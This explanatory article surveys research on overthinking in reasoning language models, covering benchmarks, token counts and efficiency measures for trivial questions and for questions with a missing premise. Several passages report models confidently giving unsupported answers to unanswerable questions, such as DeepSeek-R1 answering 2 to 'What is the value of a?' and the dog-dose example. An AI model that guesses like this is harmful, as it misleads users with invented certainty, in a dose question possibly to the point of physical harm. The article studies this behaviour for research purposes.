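# Overthinking on trivial, unanswerable and missing-premise questions by reasoning models

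## Reasoning models, and what counts as thinking too long

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long stretch of working before they give an answer. The working helps on hard problems, but often doesn't on very easy questions or questions that have no answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", it gave 13 solutions, although it had the right answer almost at once. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was asked "What is the value of a?" with no other information about a. It wrote for several minutes, which was far too long, and then made the further mistake of giving an answer, 2.

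### How developers make a reasoning model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It produces tokens one at a time, and each one depends on the user's question and everything the model has written so far. More tokens take more time and computation, which is why researchers count them.

Developers train an ordinary model (many papers say "non-reasoning") to follow instructions and answer directly, perhaps with a few lines of working in the answer. They train a reasoning model further, so that it writes a trace, also called the chain of thought, before it answers. A trace typically contains attempts, checks and changes of approach. When papers say a model is "thinking", they mean that it is writing a trace, and not necessarily anything more.

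OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the first such model, and the company's decision to show users a summary instead of the raw traces. Researchers who read traces closely therefore work mostly with open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Some later models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, let users turn the trace on or off, which allows the cleanest comparisons because the same model answers both ways.

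One way to make a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. In each training step, the model makes 16 separate attempts at each of 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Each attempt includes a reasoning trace and an answer. A program checks the answer by comparing it with a stored one if it is mathematical, or by running it against test cases if it is code. The program also checks that the trace sits between the right markers. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the average of its group of 16, then adjusts the model to make the text of better-than-average attempts more probable and the text of worse ones less probable. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American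 mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to a peak of 77.9%.

The reward in this procedure depended on the final answer and the format, not on the length of the trace. The traces still grew steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. Every problem came with a stored answer or a set of tests to check against.

DeepSeek-R1 itself went through a longer training process. Its developers trained it on worked examples before and between the rounds of reinforcement learning, and for general questions they added rewards from other models that scored helpfulness and safety. This mixture of imitation and reinforcement has become the dominant approach, according to a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*.

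The other route is distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another. Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to generate 800,000 samples and trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on them, without reinforcement learning. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 47.0% for a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. Because distilled models learn to imitate whole traces, they can pick up the original model's tendencies in reasoning length along with its skill.

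### Why developers expected longer traces to help

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the compute used in training and with the compute used for each answer. Researchers call the second relation test-time scaling. OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute.

It should hold because each token depends on the text already written, so a model can use its trace like scratch paper, writing down an intermediate result, testing it and going back if it fails. Guo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems from 2024 competitions. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 tokens of trace, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. The two models differ in many other ways, but the amount of text alone does not seem to explain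 the gap. When the team drew 16 attempts per problem from GPT-4o and took the majority answer, accuracy hardly changed, although the 16 attempts together used more tokens than one attempt by DeepSeek-R1. The later parts of a trace can build on the earlier ones and correct them, which separate attempts cannot do for each other.

The same expectation extended to defective questions. A model that rereads the question and checks its own steps should be more likely to notice that a number is missing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) write in *AbstentionBench* that one might expect this of reasoning models, but they report the opposite.

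### Too long for which question

Overthinking means writing more reasoning than the improvement in the answer justifies. Judging it requires looking at the question as well as the reasoning trace, because a token count alone is not enough. DeepSeek-R1 used more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest of the 2024 competition problems, and may well have needed them. But a few hundred tokens are too many for working out how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres, which *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives as a typical question from its easy set.

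Aggarwal and colleagues ran one large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, with its reasoning trace switched off and on. On easy questions, the trace raised accuracy from 96.9% to 98.3% and used 1,632 tokens per question. On hard reasoning problems, it raised accuracy from 18.9% to 55.5%. The second gain is partly due to how the team selected the hard tasks. They kept only those on which this same model, without a trace, scored more than ten points below a much smaller model with one. Still, the comparison shows that too little reasoning, which they call underthinking, is also a fault.

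To measure excess reasoning, researchers need a rule for where it begins. Chen and colleagues treat everything after the first correct solution as inefficient. This rule is simple, but it penalizes checking. Adding up a bill a second time isn't a waste just because the first total was right, and a model in use has no answer key to show that it can stop.

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, define overthinking as starting when the return on further reasoning falls below a chosen threshold. This is closer to what the word ought to mean, since it allows for a check that has a fair chance of catching an error. They also conclude that reasoning traces are worthwhile only for questions of middling difficulty, not for trivial questions or those beyond the model's ability. Their figures support the claim about trivial questions better than the claim about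 questions that are too hard. On first-grade word problems, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 97.4% without a trace and 100% with one. On their hardest questions about dates, it scored 8.7% without a trace and 45.4% with one. The model still got most of these date questions wrong, but this was its largest gain at any level of difficulty in the two subjects they graded.

In a more recent study, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped each trace at successive points, had the model answer 16 times from each point, and marked the earliest point at which accuracy was highest. Across six open models, all released in 2025, 64.3% of the trace came after that point. The questions were far from trivial, covering mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Accuracy at the end of the full trace was 9.03 percentage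 points below the peak, though part of that drop is probably noise, since the highest of many rough estimates tends to be too high. The peak can be identified only in hindsight, so 64.3% is an ideal figure rather than a readily achievable saving.

When a question has no answer, the best possible response is to say so, and the surplus is whatever the model writes beyond what it needs to establish that. Establishing it can be difficult. In a competition problem with six interlocking conditions, finding out that a seventh is missing may be about as hard as solving the complete problem.

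### Three kinds of question

A trivial question, such as the one about the steel rod, has one answer, and the model reaches it correctly almost at once. Which questions are trivial depends on the model. When Zhang and colleagues tested simple arithmetic and logic, reasoning traces helped mainly the models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, and above that size the benefit mostly shrank towards zero.

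A missing-premise question lacks one piece of information that would give it exactly one answer. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who writes that her dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which she doesn't mention, so any definite answer is a guess, and perhaps a harmful one. "What is the value of a?" is also a missing-premise question. Researchers can produce such questions in bulk by deleting a number from school problems, and can use the original, answerable problems for comparison.

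Questions can be unanswerable for other reasons. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" rests on a false assumption, since he won only one. The collection by Kirichenko and colleagues also has questions that nobody knows the answer to, that depend on personal opinion, that concern events too recent for the model's training data, or whose intention is unclear. The team says that its categories overlap and leave gaps. They do overlap, since a request with an unclear intention often needs only one more detail from the user, like the question about the dog's dose.

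### Needless length and failure to abstain

A model that answers a trivial question correctly can have only one of the two faults, a trace that is too long. On an unanswerable question, it can also fail to abstain. Abstaining means declining to give a definite answer, by saying what is missing, asking for it, or saying "I don't know".

Studies define abstention differently, so their abstention rates are hard to compare directly. Fan and colleagues count a response as an abstention only if the model explicitly identifies the gap in the question and then declines to answer or asks for the information. Their automatic judge reads only the last two paragraphs of the response, so a doubt halfway through the trace does not count. Kirichenko and colleagues also accept caveats and expressions of uncertainty. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) treats abstention as a spectrum, with partial cases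 such as a model that says it cannot answer and then supposes an answer anyway. It also includes refusals made to avoid harm, which are a separate matter from questions that lack an answer.

The usual score is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would score 100%, so the score means little without a check for over-abstention, which is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly.

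Response length and abstention can vary independently. The examples below all come from Fan and colleagues, and each average covers every response to the relevant set of questions.

| | Abstains | Gives a definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short response | GPT-4o, on the original price of a book that Kyle bought for $19.50: points out that the discount is missing and asks for it | Gemini 1.5, on competition problems with one premise removed: 568 tokens on average, abstains on only 5.8% |
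| Long response | DeepSeek-R1, on stories with a question from a different story attached: 1,996 tokens on average, abstains on 84.3% | DeepSeek-R1, on "What is the value of a?": thousands of tokens, then the answer 2 |

Guessing isn't limited to reasoning models: Gemini 1.5, a non-reasoning model from Google, also guesses, though it uses little text to do so. The mismatched stories show that a reasoning model can also abstain at great length. One story describes how many cookies Paco ate and then asks, "How many pencils does she have?" GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of these questions, using 122 tokens on average. DeepSeek-R1 abstained only somewhat less often but used about sixteen times as much text.

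Fixing one fault may therefore not fix the other. With a hard limit on trace length, DeepSeek-R1 would use far fewer tokens on "What is the value of a?" but could still answer 2.

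## Long reasoning on trivial questions

Chen and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the first thorough study of overthinking with the sum 2 + 3. The reasoning models they tested used about twenty times as many tokens on it as ordinary models (1,953% more) and arrived at the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 901 tokens, although it had stated the answer after the first 39.

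### Thirteen solutions to one sum

QwQ gave thirteen solutions to 2 + 3, counting any part of its response that explicitly contains an answer as a solution. The model stated the sum, broke it into smaller steps and counted objects, then repeated all three. Next it checked the sum by subtraction, set up an equation, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic or a programming language might change the result.

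Chen and colleagues turned this impression into two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of a response that the model needed to reach its first correct answer, averaged over all N questions in a test:

outcome efficiency = (1/N) × Σ σᵢ × Fᵢ / Tᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the response to question i, and Fᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer. The factor σᵢ is 1 if at least one solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. For 2 + 3 the result is 39/901, or 4.3%.

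Process efficiency ignores correctness and asks how much of the response tries something new:

process efficiency = (1/N) × Σ Dᵢ / Tᵢ

Dᵢ is the number of tokens in solutions whose strategy has not appeared earlier in the same response. GPT-4o sorted QwQ's thirteen solutions into seven strategies, and only the first solution to use each strategy counts towards Dᵢ. Those seven solutions are 39, 109, 39, 29, 29, 19 and 59 tokens long, for a total of 323, or 35.8% of the response's 901 tokens.

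Both measures have odd consequences. The first counts every check as waste, as the previous section noted. The second counts anything new as efficient, so converting 2 and 3 to binary qualifies but a plain recheck does not. The 35.8% figure is too high for a sum this easy.

The team then ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. ASDIV has elementary-school word problems, GSM8K has slightly longer ones that a middle-school student should be able to solve, and MATH500 has problems from high-school competitions. The table compares the two models with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an ordinary model. Ordinary models give one solution per problem, so their outcome efficiency equals their accuracy and their process efficiency is always 100%.

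| Test set | Model | Accuracy | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3% | 1.0 | 213 | 96.3% | 100% |
| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 95.8% | 1.0 | 317 | 95.8% | 100% |
| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
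| | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.8% | 1.0 | 593 | 86.8% | 100% |
| | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

On the elementary problems, the reasoning models wrote three and a half to four times as much as the ordinary models and gained less than one percentage point in accuracy. On GSM8K, QwQ did slightly worse than the ordinary model. But the reasoning models gained six to ten points on the competition problems, so a good deal of their extra text there was useful.

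### More solutions on easier problems

In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. On ASDIV, QwQ's first solution took 287 tokens on average, 38.7% of the response. The second solution was often a recheck of the first by the same method, the third tended to use another method, and new methods became rarer from the fourth onwards.

The models also produced more solutions for easier problems. On the two easiest of MATH500's five levels, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions and DeepSeek-R1 4.6, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on the two hardest. The total number of tokens still rose steadily with difficulty.

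Total token counts hide how often a model repeats its work, because each total is the number of solutions multiplied by their average length. Dividing the figures in the table gives about 210 tokens per solution for QwQ on ASDIV and about 750 on MATH500. Solutions are about three and a half times as long on MATH500, but the number of solutions is only slightly lower, at 3.2 compared with 3.5. A hard problem gets a long trace mainly because each attempt is long. An easy problem gets a shorter trace, but it is still several times longer than necessary because the model keeps solving the problem again. Judged by token counts alone, these models would appear to match their effort to the difficulty of the problem.

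### Questions that small models always get right

Even ASDIV is not trivial for every model, since strong ordinary models miss about 4% of it. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) built a stricter test, S1-Bench, with 422 short questions in English and Chinese. The questions cover simple reasoning, common knowledge, easy instructions and short texts to classify. Human annotators and language models first judged that each question was clear and easy. Then four ordinary models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters had to answer it correctly in all ten tries at each of three randomness settings. The team simplified any question that failed, and dropped it if it still failed after three rounds.

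The small ordinary models needed 42 tokens on average, while the 28 reasoning models needed 578, or 13.8 times as many. Closed models used fewer tokens than open ones: OpenAI's o4-mini used 130, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used 166 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 309, while DeepSeek-R1 used 646 and QwQ-32B used 720. Part of the 13.8-fold difference comes from comparing different models, so the Qwen3 results are better evidence of the effect of reasoning. Qwen3-32B answered every question correctly in 103 tokens with its reasoning trace off, and got 99.9% right in 669 tokens with it on.

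On S1-Bench, reasoning models wrote the most excess text on requests with many acceptable answers, such as naming an English word with three letters. They averaged 673 tokens on the English instruction questions, while small ordinary models averaged 8. The reasoning models found a valid answer quickly and then kept considering alternatives. Across the benchmark, they used similar numbers of tokens to reach a first solution, and some used more in total mostly because they solved the question again more times. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found on school mathematics.

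Many traces open with a remark about the question's difficulty, such as that it looks simple. In 18 of the 23 models the team compared, responses that began this way were longer than the model's average. The team also trained a small classifier to tell S1-Bench questions from hard competition problems, using only a model's internal state after it had processed the question. On MATH500, which was not in the classifier's training data, the classifier for one distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model labelled 28% of the easiest level as hard and 91% of the hardest level. Information about difficulty is therefore present before the trace begins, but the trace's length reflects it poorly.

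### Arithmetic, dates and puzzles

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic calculation, including sums, division, sorting and medians. They generated fresh numbers for every test so that models could not have memorised the answers. In their main comparison, reasoning models used 6,780 tokens and ordinary models used 378, and the longer responses were less accurate.

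Those two figures come from a single pair of Microsoft models. Phi-4, an ordinary model, scored 78.9% with 379 tokens, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 69.5% with 6,781. Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% with 6,066. Other reasoning models in the study used about half as much text as these two, and some scored higher than comparable ordinary models. The small Phi-4-mini scored 54.6%, and its reasoning version scored 70.2%. The reasoning model Qwen3-14B scored 86.5%, against 63.7% for the older, ordinary Qwen2.5-14B. The study therefore shows that reasoning models consistently write much longer answers, but the loss of accuracy applies to the larger Phi models, not to reasoning models in general.

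The tasks are also harder than they sound, since many involve lists of 8 to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and adding 64 such numbers takes many steps. The individual examples are better evidence about trivial questions. On one division problem, Phi-4 gave the right answer in 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and verified the same result three times. The team read about 5,000 responses by hand and judged that extra steps had usefully broken the problem down in about 11% of the traces. Most of the other long traces repeated checks, contradicted themselves or went off topic.

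The study includes some stronger models with adjustable reasoning effort. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, but used about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% with reasoning switched off and at most 93% with it on. Models at this level have almost no room to improve on basic arithmetic by reasoning longer.

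Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues tested 14 open models on simple queries, such as finding the date 1,000 days from now, with reasoning switched on and off where the model allowed it. Simple tasks took five to twenty times as long with reasoning. On the easiest date questions, reasoning raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy from 95.9% to 99.4% and lengthened its responses from 71 words to 261. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.5%, and its responses grew from 118 words to 1,022. The team estimates that 80% of the added text on GSM8K brought no measurable gain.

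That GSM8K comparison probably overstates the benefit of the reasoning trace. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a smaller and older model that isn't a reasoning model, scored 95.8% on the same test set, so Qwen3's terse mode seems to have been a weak baseline. On questions that mainly require recalling a fact, the trace made a negligible difference regardless of difficulty.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested models on puzzles whose difficulty can be set exactly, such as the Tower of Hanoi with more or fewer discs. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat comparable reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. On the easy puzzles, reasoning models often found the right solution early in their traces and then went on to explore wrong ones.

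Critics of the paper mostly attacked its conclusions about the hard puzzles. A reply by Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the longest lists of moves exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Neither objection affects the easy puzzles. However, the answer to an easy puzzle is also a list of moves, so an ordinary model that writes the list is already working step by step. The result therefore shows that a separate reasoning trace adds little on easy puzzles, but not that they need no reasoning.

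### Models in 2026

The closed models in S1-Bench date from 2025, and measurements of newer ones mostly use harder questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, running eight models current in early 2026 on nine benchmarks. They report that one model may use 900% more thinking tokens than another on the same query. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash solved a contest problem about a lottery by much the same method, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749.

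Providers charge for the trace at the same rate as for the answer, so a model with longer traces can cost more despite a lower list price. Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more than GPT-5.2 over the whole set of tasks, although its list price was 78% lower. In 55 of 252 comparisons between two models on a task, the model with the lower list price cost more. Excluding the cost of the traces eliminated 70% of these reversals. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a later count that found reversals in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons.

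We can learn little about trivial questions from contest mathematics. The closest test in the study is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They are often too obscure to be trivial, but they require little reasoning because a model mostly either knows the fact or doesn't. Dividing the study's totals by the number of questions gives about 310 tokens of trace per question for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 1,090 for GPT-5.2 and nearly 7,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues found that a trace barely helped older open models on recall tests, including SimpleQA. Much of this text was therefore probably unnecessary, but the price study cannot confirm this because it did not relate cost to accuracy.

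The user's settings also affect how long a model reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at high effort and GPT-5 Mini at medium, while several other models offered no control over the length of the reasoning trace. *The Price of Thinking* examined what happens when a developer doesn't specify the settings. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had documented defaults of high effort and adaptive thinking, in which the model varies how much it reasons, and a developer who wanted no trace had to switch thinking off. A developer who sends easy questions to such a model without changing the defaults relies on the model to stop reasoning at the right point.

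The October 2026 study by Guan and colleagues gives some idea of how good that judgement is in open models. Overall, 64.3% of the trace came after the point of highest accuracy, but the share varied between test sets. It was 61.4% on graduate-level science questions and 78.8% on MATH500, the easiest of the four sets, where it reached 92% for one Qwen3 model. Even MATH500 was not trivial, since the models solved only 69% of it without a trace. Still, the pattern matches what Chen, Xu and colleagues saw two years earlier, when the surplus was largest on the easier problems.

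### Whether extra checking is cheap insurance

Long reasoning on trivial questions may still be worthwhile if the few hundred extra tokens used on each one occasionally catch an error.

Whether they are depends on four quantities. Let r be the chance that the further text turns a wrong answer into a right one, s the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one, V the value of a right answer, and c the cost of the tokens. The checking pays if

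(r − s) × V > c

On trivial questions, r is close to zero because there are hardly any wrong answers for reasoning to correct. The small ordinary models in S1-Bench were right every time without a reasoning trace. For large models, s is also close to zero. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 answered all 422 questions correctly in all five attempts, so any doubts they raised while reasoning did not make the final answer wrong. The reasoning neither improved nor reduced accuracy, and it used several times as many tokens as the answer itself.

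Small reasoning models did worse. A distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters got 81.5% of S1-Bench right. Zhang, Nie and colleagues found wrong final answers whose traces contained the right one. In one case, the model reached the right answer at once, but repeated checking led it to abandon that answer. The model s1.1-7B scored 88.6%. Only 89.0% of its responses had a trace that ended properly and an answer after it, so nearly all its losses came from responses without a usable final answer rather than from wrong answers.

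On elementary word problems, which are slightly harder, further reasoning can sometimes correct a wrong first solution. The 92% figure from Chen, Xu and colleagues means that a later solution was the first correct one in up to 8% of the responses that contained a correct answer. This is an upper limit on the benefit because their count includes responses where the model found a correct solution but ended on a different answer, so it doesn't account for cases where further reasoning did harm.

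Both effects appear when the same model is tested with and without its trace. In the OptimalThinkingBench results from the previous section, the trace raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy on easy questions by 1.4 points and used 1,632 tokens per question. That is one more right answer for every 71 questions, or about 117,000 tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens for September 2026, including $0.50 for Grok-4.1-Fast, $30 for GPT-5.5 and $60 for the much older o1. At those rates, the additional right answer would cost about 6 cents, $3.50 and $7, respectively. That is worth paying to get a medical dose right, but not a quiz question. These figures leave out the time the user spends waiting for the trace on all 71 questions.

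That calculation treats the trace as a whole, but the first check seems to be much more useful than the later ones. When Chen, Xu and colleagues retrained QwQ on responses that stopped after one confirming solution, its accuracy on MATH500 went from 93.0% to 92.8%, and it used a little over half as many tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a cruder intervention, which made the distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters less likely to produce words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", since these tend to start another round of doubt. Its responses to MATH500 became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and accuracy hardly changed at any level of difficulty. This result comes from one very small model, and small models are the most likely to get stuck reflecting.

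On harder questions, how many times a model should confirm its answer before stopping depends on the model. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues tested a rule on date questions of medium difficulty that stopped the model as soon as it had confirmed the same answer twice in a row. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, this raised accuracy from 52.9% to 62.2% and halved the length of the reasoning. That model tends to find a right answer early, then explore alternatives and sometimes abandon it. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the same rule cut accuracy from 83.8% to 68.9%, because its early answers are usually wrong and it needs more steps to correct them. Requiring a third confirmation brought its accuracy back up to 80.2%, still with about 40% less text than the full trace.

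Measurements by Guan and colleagues suggest that the risk of losing a right answer also grows with difficulty. On MATH500, accuracy at the end of the trace was 1.8 points below its peak, while on the graduate-level science questions it was 17 points below. Noise in the estimates inflates both figures somewhat. When the team recalculated with four answers per point instead of 16, the average drop over all tests rose from 9.0 to 11.1 points, so with more than 16 it would probably be below 9.0. Noise should matter most where a model is unsure of its answer, as on the science questions, but even the 1.8-point drop on MATH500 may include little real loss of accuracy.

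The defence therefore justifies one check, and longer checking on problems where a model's first answer is often wrong, but not a second, fifth or thirteenth solution to 2 + 3. On questions that easy, a large model's continued reasoning adds expense and delay but very rarely makes the final answer wrong.

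## Questions with a missing premise

If James runs three sprints three times a week and each sprint is 60 metres, he runs 540 metres a week. Without the sprint length, the total can't be calculated, though the problem still looks like ordinary school arithmetic. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 582 such incomplete problems. It wrote 3,246 tokens on average, compared with 1,226 on the complete versions, and abstained on only 16.5% of the incomplete ones. Long traces on trivial questions mostly waste tokens, but on these problems they usually end in an unsupported answer.

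### From one valid answer to none or many

Fan and colleagues define these problems by counting valid answers. Write P for the premises, Q for the question and F(P, Q) for the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Removing one premise leaves a smaller set, P′. The shortened problem has a missing premise if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the bars give the number of answers in the set. James's problem has three premises: three sprints per session, three sessions a week and 60 metres per sprint. Together they give exactly one answer, 540 metres. Without the length of a sprint, no number of metres follows from what remains, so the count falls from one to zero.

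Another method is to count every answer consistent with the remaining premises, instead of only those that can be proved from them. Removing the premise then raises the count, since every possible sprint length gives a possible total. This count is more informative when only a few answers are possible. If x² = 9 and x is positive, x must be 3, but without the second condition it could be 3 or −3. By either count, the shortened problem no longer has exactly one answer, which is all the definition requires.

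Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They call a question under-specified whenever its context supports no answer or more than one, even if no single added fact would fix it.

### Formulas, conventions and reasonable defaults

The definition depends on what counts as an answer. The remaining premises imply that James runs nine times the length of one sprint. If that counts as an answer, the shortened problem still has exactly one answer and no premise is missing. This seems wrong in James's case, because the question asks for a number of metres.

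The right response is less clear for one of the test questions, "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" A student who asks this may be wondering whether the expression equals ln a + ln b, and "it doesn't simplify" would be a correct and useful reply. But the automatic judge is instructed to treat a formula with variables as a definite answer, so this reply could count as a failure to abstain unless it also explained that the values of a and b are missing.

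A convention may also supply the missing fact. A problem that doesn't mention the number of days in a week is still complete, because every reader knows it. Mathematical symbols are harder to judge. When asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, Gemini 1.5 replied that γ usually stands for the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, but that Ξ has no fixed value, and gave no answer. The reasoning model s1.1-32B considered adding the letters' positions in the Greek alphabet, which gives 17, then used their values as Greek numerals, 3 and 60, and answered 63, which would be correct in a text about ancient numerals. Fan and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by requiring every formula to contain an unassigned variable that isn't a commonly recognised constant.

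Sometimes a reader can reasonably assume a default. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) point out that a person asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name the one in their own country. Reasoning models were more likely to estimate a missing number, for example by taking a common number of students for a campus and calculating with it. Assuming the country is reasonable because the asker probably meant that one and would confirm it if asked, but a typical campus size is very weak evidence of the size of the campus in the question.

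### Four sets of incomplete problems

Fan and colleagues built four test sets. The simplest has 50 formulas, such as ln(a + b), that a program generated by nesting variables and operators up to three levels deep. The undefined variables should be obvious, however complicated the formula looks.

For the next set, the team shuffled the stories and questions in SVAMP, a collection of elementary-school word problems, and kept 300 mismatched pairs after checking by hand that they were unsolvable. The question about pencils attached to a story about cookies is one of these pairs. They fit the definition awkwardly because adding the number of pencils would produce an answer, but there was never a sensible complete problem to compare them with.

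The 582 GSM8K items fit the definition more closely. The team took problems with two or three numerical conditions, deleted one condition at random, and had people discard any problem that was still solvable. The competition problems in MATH500 were too intricate for random deletion, so the team read all of them, chose 58 and removed a necessary premise from each. Both sets keep the complete originals, so a model's responses to the two versions can be compared to see the effect of the deletion.

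Length covers the whole response, including the trace. The team counted tokens with each open model's own tokenizer and used the providers' counts for closed models. Tokenizers split text into tokens differently, so comparing two lengths from the same model is safer than comparing lengths across models. GPT-4o judged whether each response abstained.

### Longer responses, and usually fewer abstentions

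The table shows results for eight of the twelve models. The lengths are average tokens on GSM8K.

| Model | Type | Complete problem | Premise missing | Abstains, GSM8K | Abstains, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 | ordinary | 156 | 103 | 54.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | ordinary | 148 | 131 | 53.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ordinary | 246 | 219 | 44.0% | 15.4% |
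| o1 | reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 3.8% |

When a premise was missing, all the reasoning models wrote much more, while all the ordinary models wrote slightly less. The two groups differed less clearly in how often they abstained. Ordinary models also did poorly, answering about half of the incomplete GSM8K problems, and most reasoning models answered even more of them.

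The two models built on Qwen2.5-32B give the closest comparison. On incomplete GSM8K problems, the distilled model used ten times as many tokens as the ordinary one and abstained about half as often. On the formulas, their abstention rates were almost the same (42% and 44%), even though the distilled model averaged 12,911 tokens and the ordinary one 285.

OpenAI's o1 is the main exception. Its responses more than doubled in length when a premise was missing, but it abstained on 55.7% of the GSM8K items, more than any ordinary model tested. Its lead over Gemini 1.5 is only about seven problems out of 582. Its lead over GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model, is more convincing because it appears on all four sets. For example, o1 abstained on 78% of the formulas against GPT-4o's 70%, and on 30.8% of the MATH items against 15.4%. Training a model to reason evidently doesn't have to make it worse at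 abstaining, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to show what made the difference.

Every model did poorly on the MATH items. Gemma-2-27B abstained most often, on 38.5% of them, but it also abstained on 11.5% of the complete problems. The percentages fit a total of 52 items better than the stated 58. Each problem therefore changes a score by about two points, and DeepSeek-R1's 3.8% would be two problems.

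One of these problems shows why the gaps are hard to find. Of 360 students, 180 take calculus, 75 take calculus and chemistry, 75 take physics and chemistry, and 30 take physics and calculus. These pairs include the 15 students who take all three subjects. Another 15 take none, and twice as many students take chemistry as physics. After correcting for the overlaps, the physics and chemistry enrollments add up to 330, so 110 students take physics. If the problem didn't state the two-to-one ratio, the number taking physics could be anything from 90 to 195. The wording would still look complete, so a reader would find the gap only by doing the calculation.

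The published results for two other reasoning models, s1.1-32B and QwQ-32B, appear to contain a copying error. The average lengths on complete problems are identical for both models, at 1,896 tokens on GSM8K and 5,037 on MATH. The text of the paper gives about 1,800 tokens for QwQ on GSM8K, so the s1.1 figures are more doubtful. The lengths on incomplete GSM8K problems differ, at 5,024 tokens for s1.1 and 4,780 for QwQ, and both are longer than any in the table.

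### Guesses about what the user meant

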